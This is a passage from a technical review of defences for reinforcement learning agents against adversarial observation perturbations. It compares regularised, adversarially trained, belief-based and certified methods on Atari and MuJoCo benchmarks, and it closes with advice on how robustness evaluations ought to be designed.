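Protection carries over only partly. Defences often weaken other attacks with the same budget, though rarely as much as they weaken the attack used in training. A defence can fail completely when the attacker exceeds that budget or exploits something the defence relies on.

### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues built a defence on their theorem that an attacker's damage is limited by the largest change in the victim's action probabilities. During training, they add a penalty for that change to the agent's usual loss. For PPO, the penalty at each visited state is half the squared action distance that the maximal action difference attack maximises, taken at the worst observation within the budget. The resulting agent, SA-PPO, in effect trains against that attack. The DQN version, SA-DQN, has the penalty

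max{ max over ŝ and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c },

where ŝ is any observation within the budget and a* is the agent's choice at the true state. The penalty reaches its minimum once a* leads every other action by at least c at every permitted observation.

Computing the penalty means finding the worst permitted observation. Zhang and colleagues either search for it with noisy gradient steps, which can miss it, or use convex relaxation. Convex relaxation replaces the network's nonlinear units with linear bounds, which gives an upper limit on how far the output can move.

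The penalty does not quite match the theorem, because the theorem concerns the worst of all possible states and training covers only the states the agent visits. The penalty also treats harmless and disastrous changes of action alike.

SA-DQN and SA-PPO still worked well against perturbations of the size used in training. When a PGD attack changed pixels by one grey level, SA-DQN still scored 21 in Pong, and its BankHeist score fell only from 1,235 to 1,232. In Freeway it scored 30 with and without the attack, compared with 34 for an ordinary DQN that wasn't attacked. On Humanoid, the strongest of five attacks reduced SA-PPO's average reward from 6,624 to 6,074, and ordinary PPO's from 5,271 to 884. Protection was weaker on Hopper, where the Robust Sarsa attack cut SA-PPO's reward from 3,523 to 1,403.

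### Larger budgets and fixed masks

Tekgul and Marchal tested SA-DQN agents at perturbation budgets of 0.01 to 0.05, although the agents had been trained to resist changes of one grey level, about 0.004. They also tested Visual Foresight, which replaces suspicious observations with predicted ones. The table gives average scores over ten games.

| Game and defence | ε | No attack | FGSM | UAP-O mask | Averaged-gradient mask |
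|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, SA-DQN | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| | 0.02 | 21.0 | −14.6 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| | 0.05 | 21.0 | −21.0 | −20.6 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, SA-DQN | 0.01 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | 0.02 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 29.4 | 30.0 |
| | 0.05 | 30.0 | 21.1 | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Pong, Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 0.4 | −21.0 |
| | 0.05 | 21.0 | 21.0 | −14.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway, Visual Foresight | 0.01 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 25.8 | 20.9 |
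| | 0.05 | 32.0 | 32.6 | 23.9 | 0.0 |

Tekgul and Marchal report that regularised agents weaken at perturbation budgets of 0.05 and above, and that universal perturbations destroy their performance in Pong. But the Pong agent already collapsed at 0.02, under FGSM as well as universal masks, so it is vulnerable to the size of the perturbation more than to its universality. Below 0.02, protection carried over to the masks without loss.

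Visual Foresight has the opposite pattern. It withstood FGSM at every budget, but not masks in Pong. In Freeway it recovered much of the score at a budget of 0.01, but at 0.05 the averaged-gradient mask reduced the score to zero.

### Training against an attacker

A more obvious defence is to attack the agent during training so that it learns to cope. Simple versions of this have done badly. Zhang and colleagues trained a PPO agent on Hopper with a critic-based attack on half the steps. Its average reward was only 174 without an attack and 69 under the same attack. A DQN trained on attacked frames scored 10 in Pong without an attack and −21 under PGD. One likely reason is that an agent under heavy attack rarely succeeds, so it gets little useful feedback.

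In alternating training, researchers freeze the agent while they train an adversary, then freeze the adversary while they train the agent, and repeat. This gives the adversary time to adapt. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* uses this method with SA-RL, and Sun and colleagues use it with PA-AD. Agents trained this way can learn to resist learned attacks in particular, which may be why Robust Sarsa harmed four of them more than SA-RL did.

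In *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) compared several defences under six attacks. They trained 17 agents per method and reported median performance. Their worst-case method, ARPO, trains the agent to maximise its return against an adversary that minimises it. BAR-PPO, their proposal, combines ordinary training with training against an adversary whose objective is to change the agent's action probabilities as much as possible.

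| Robot and agent | No attack | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, ordinary PPO | 4,662 | 4,507 | 1,062 | 719 | 336 |
| Walker2d, SA-PPO | 4,875 | 4,833 | 2,775 | 3,356 | 997 |
| Walker2d, ARPO | 2,095 | 1,944 | 1,360 | 1,270 | 1,460 |
| Walker2d, BAR-PPO | 4,732 | 4,750 | 4,646 | 4,285 | 2,699 |
| Ant, ordinary PPO | 5,381 | 1,768 | 1,097 | −1,398 | −3,107 |
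| Ant, SA-PPO | 5,367 | 5,114 | 4,396 | 4,227 | 2,355 |
| Ant, ARPO | 1,709 | 1,839 | 1,661 | 1,648 | 1,675 |
| Ant, BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 4,843 | 4,171 | 3,367 | 2,825 |

SA-PPO and BAR-PPO both train against perturbations that change the action probabilities. Maximal action difference is an attack of this kind, and it barely affects either of them. PA-AD, with the same budget, removes 80% of SA-PPO's return on Walker2d and 43% of BAR-PPO's. Some protection does carry over, since both still do far better than ordinary PPO, but testing only with maximal action difference would greatly exaggerate how robust they are.

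### Why worst-case training can lower ordinary performance

ARPO protects most evenly against the different kinds of attack, but without any attack its agents received 32% less reward than ordinary PPO agents on Hopper and 72% less on HalfCheetah.

Li, Lv and colleagues argue that this conflict comes from how the agents learn. They consider only perturbations that leave the best action unchanged. An agent that takes the best action in every state then loses nothing under attack, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one. This result follows almost directly from the restriction. It doesn't cover an attacker who hides a pedestrian, or the earlier ring of three states, where the attacker can show a state that calls for a different action.

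Even under this restriction, training may not find the best policy. Gradient methods improve a policy in small steps and stop where no small step helps. A worst-case adversary sharply lowers the estimated return of fragile policies, so training can stop at a mediocre robust policy if the policies between it and a better one are fragile. In a small example with two states and two actions, training got stuck at a poor solution from about a third of the starting policies.

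SA-PPO's results support the view that much of the conflict is avoidable. Without an attack, it scored higher than ARPO on all four robots, and its worst score under attack was also higher on all of them except Walker2d. BAR-PPO's worst score under attack was higher than that of either method on every robot.

Whether worst-case training is worthwhile depends partly on how often attacks occur. Suppose only average return matters, and every attacked episode yields the lowest return in these experiments. ARPO then beats ordinary PPO only if attackers disturb more than about 44% of episodes on Ant, 52% on Hopper, 73% on Walker2d and 74% on HalfCheetah. BAR-PPO beats PPO above about 6% on Ant and HalfCheetah, and even without attacks on Hopper and Walker2d. If a fall could injure someone, it would be worth giving up more performance in unattacked episodes than this calculation suggests.

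### Inferring the true state from history

An agent can also use its memory to work out where it really is. Suppose an attacker can misreport the agent's position in a corridor by at most one square. If the agent sees square 5, it must be on 4, 5 or 6. After moving one square right, it must be on 5, 6 or 7. If it then sees 8, it can only be on 7. The set of states still possible is called the belief.

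Belief-based Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, takes the action with the best worst case over the belief M:

max over a of min over m in M of Q(m, a).

It uses the same reasoning to compute the values it learns from. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tested whether the protection comes from this training or from the rule for choosing actions. Its variant, PB-GT, uses the cautious rule to gather experience under attack, but learns ordinary Q-values and uses no belief after training.

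| Task and agent | No attack | Random perturbation | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 grid, ordinary | 7 | – | −612 |
| 5 × 5 grid, belief-based | −687 | – | −435 |
| Continuous grid, ordinary | 4.1 | 4.3 | −18.1 |
| Continuous grid, belief-based | 3.7 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| CartPole, ordinary | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| CartPole, belief-based | 500 | 484 | 420 |

PB-GT did about as well under attack as ordinary Q-learning on both grids, and worse on CartPole. Adding the cautious rule to an ordinary CartPole network, without further training, kept its score at 500 under random perturbations and a search-based attack. Most of the protection therefore comes from the rule, which has to run at every step and made decisions 2.3 to 34 times slower.

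The 5 × 5 grid shows how harmful caution can be. The belief-based agent did worse without an attack than under its learned attackers, and about 70% of its attack-free episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps. With the same Q-values but no worst-case rule, its median score was 7. Readings far from the truth can narrow the belief, as in the corridor, whereas accurate readings of 5 and then 6 leave three squares possible. On the grid, the belief averaged 3.6 squares without an attack and 2.5 with one. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the loss was so large because one square is a big error on such a small map. They report that the loss in Pong was only about one point in the 2024 experiments.

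The method also depends on its assumptions about the attack budget and the environment's dynamics. If a false observation is further from the truth than the agent expects, the belief can exclude the true state. DP-DQN, the version for images, did far worse in Freeway under SHIFT-I than under PGD. A slippery floor could make the belief wrong even if every observation is accurate, because the agent would miscalculate where its actions had taken it.

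### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation in a stated set, including those no one has tried. Convex relaxation can certify that no perturbation within the budget changes an agent's action. Zhang and colleagues certified every action their SA-DQN took in Pong against perturbations of up to one grey level, which also guarantees its score in those games. The collapse at 0.02 is consistent with this because that budget is about five times larger.

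In RoadRunner, only 47.5% of actions could be certified. A 50-step PGD attack didn't reduce the score, but other attacks still might. If even one action might change, the game can unfold differently from that point, and a full guarantee has to cover every way it could unfold.

Randomised smoothing offers a way to certify the average return directly. The agent adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each observation. The noisy observations with and without an attack then overlap, which limits how much the attack can change the agent's behaviour. If the perturbation has total l2 size ε, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at most

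2Φ(ε/2σ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An agent that averages 480 under noise, with returns between 0 and 500, is guaranteed at least 480 − 0.383 × 500 ≈ 289 when ε = σ. At ε = 4σ, the guarantee falls to about 3.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend such guarantees to agents that dislike variable returns. For a return R, their measure is

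(1/β) log E[exp(βR)] ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var[R], with β < 0.

They estimate the bound from simulated episodes and allow for sampling error at the 99% level.

The guarantee's budget covers the whole episode, whereas most attacks have a new budget at every step. CartPole has four readings and up to 500 steps, so changing each reading by 0.05 at every step gives a total l2 size of up to 0.05 × √2,000 ≈ 2.2. If this change and the CartPole noise of σ = 0.2 are in the same sensor units, that total is about 11σ, and the guarantee is practically worthless.

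The derivation also assumes that the attacker perturbs only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues justified this for the l2 norm in 2021, and their argument extends to l1 because an l1 budget is stricter. Li, Panda and Xiang state their result for every finite p, but for p above 2 an attacker can do more by spreading the perturbation over many steps. Their experiments use only l1 and l2.

Moderately risk-averse training raised the certified bounds in Lunar Lander, CartPole and a machine-maintenance task, but too much risk aversion lowered them. In the maintenance task, a cautious agent repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to delay a necessary repair. An overly cautious agent wastes money on repairs the machine doesn't need.

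### Keeping the task possible

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* limits the training attacker to prevent this kind of excessive caution. At every state and action, the best policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn

Q_worst + α(Q_normal − Q_worst),

where Q_normal is the best achievable value without an attack and Q_worst is the best achievable value under the strongest one. The share α runs from 0, which allows any attack within the budget, to 1, which allows none that lowers the best achievable value.

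Suppose a robot can cross a narrow bridge, take a detour or stay where it is. If the attacker uses its full allowance, the values are roughly:

| Choice | No attack | Strongest attack | α = 0.6 | α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 10 | −1 | 5.6 | 7.8 |
| Detour | 8 | 5 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot trained against the strongest attack takes the detour, and so does one trained with α = 0.6. If there is no detour, the robot trained against the strongest attack stays at home, while the one trained with α = 0.6 still crosses the bridge. Similarly, in the paper's grid world, an agent using standard worst-case planning avoids the path to the goal, while one using the version with α = 0.3 reaches it.

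In larger tasks nobody knows the best achievable values, so the method estimates them using a slowly updated copy of the agent. A critic predicts the return at different attack strengths, and the attacker usually stays below the highest strength that meets the limit. Occasional stronger attacks keep the critic's estimates accurate.

In tests on HalfCheetah, agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well mainly at that strength. Training at random strengths gave broader protection, and α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. These results, from one robot and three training runs, show that protection carries over between strengths of gradient attack, but not that it extends to learned attackers that plan ahead.

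### From false observations to changed dynamics

A policy can resist false observations and still be vulnerable to changed dynamics, as the coin-tossing agent shows. A policy that reacts less to its sensors might even be worse at correcting for a slippery floor, though none of the comparisons above tested this.

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, studied whether protection carries over between two changes to the dynamics. They trained controllers against an adversary that applies forces. Such an adversary can destabilise training by pushing ever harder, so theirs maximises the ratio

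accumulated cost / accumulated squared force.

A larger force benefits the adversary only if the cost grows proportionally faster than the squared force. Taken literally, the ratio also rewards the adversary for applying almost no force, because the cost stays positive as the force approaches zero. Adding a constant to the denominators in the training updates limits this incentive.

When balancing two linked poles on a cart, their controller had the lowest cost of the methods compared at every force tested, including one beyond the training range. It also had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of altered masses, which it had not seen in training. The advantage was smaller with a single pole.

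### What an evaluation has to include

A claim of robustness needs to specify what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the defence. Tests should include larger perturbations than those used in training, since SA-DQN had a perfect score in Pong at a perturbation size of 0.01 but lost almost every point at 0.02.

The return without an attack is also essential. On Ant, ARPO lost less than 4% of its return under the strongest attack and BAR-PPO lost 44%, but BAR-PPO still had a higher return under all six attacks. "No attack" should also count as one of the attacker's options, because the belief-based agent did so badly on the small grid when it was not attacked.

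Testing an agent against one attack can't replace testing it against the others. On Hopper, the most damaging attack was SA-RL for ordinary PPO, PA-AD for SA-PPO and Robust Sarsa for BAR-PPO. WocaR-PPO, which estimates worst-case returns during training, had the highest Hopper score under PA-AD, at 2,124. But Robust Sarsa reduced its score to 1,171, below the worst scores of both SA-PPO and BAR-PPO.

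Attackers also need to train against the complete defence. On the small grid, the belief-based agent averaged −159 against attackers that couldn't see its belief and −435 against those that could. An attack may also fail only because the attacker learned nothing. In four of five training runs against the belief-based CartPole agent, one learned attacker never ended an episode. Venkatesh and colleagues rightly didn't count this as evidence of robustness, and trained another attacker with a reward for tilting the pole.

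Agents meant for general use need to be tested against other perturbation models, including fixed masks, slowly changing errors, believable false images and altered dynamics. For example, slowly changing errors toppled walking robots that had trained against ordinary worst-case perturbations.
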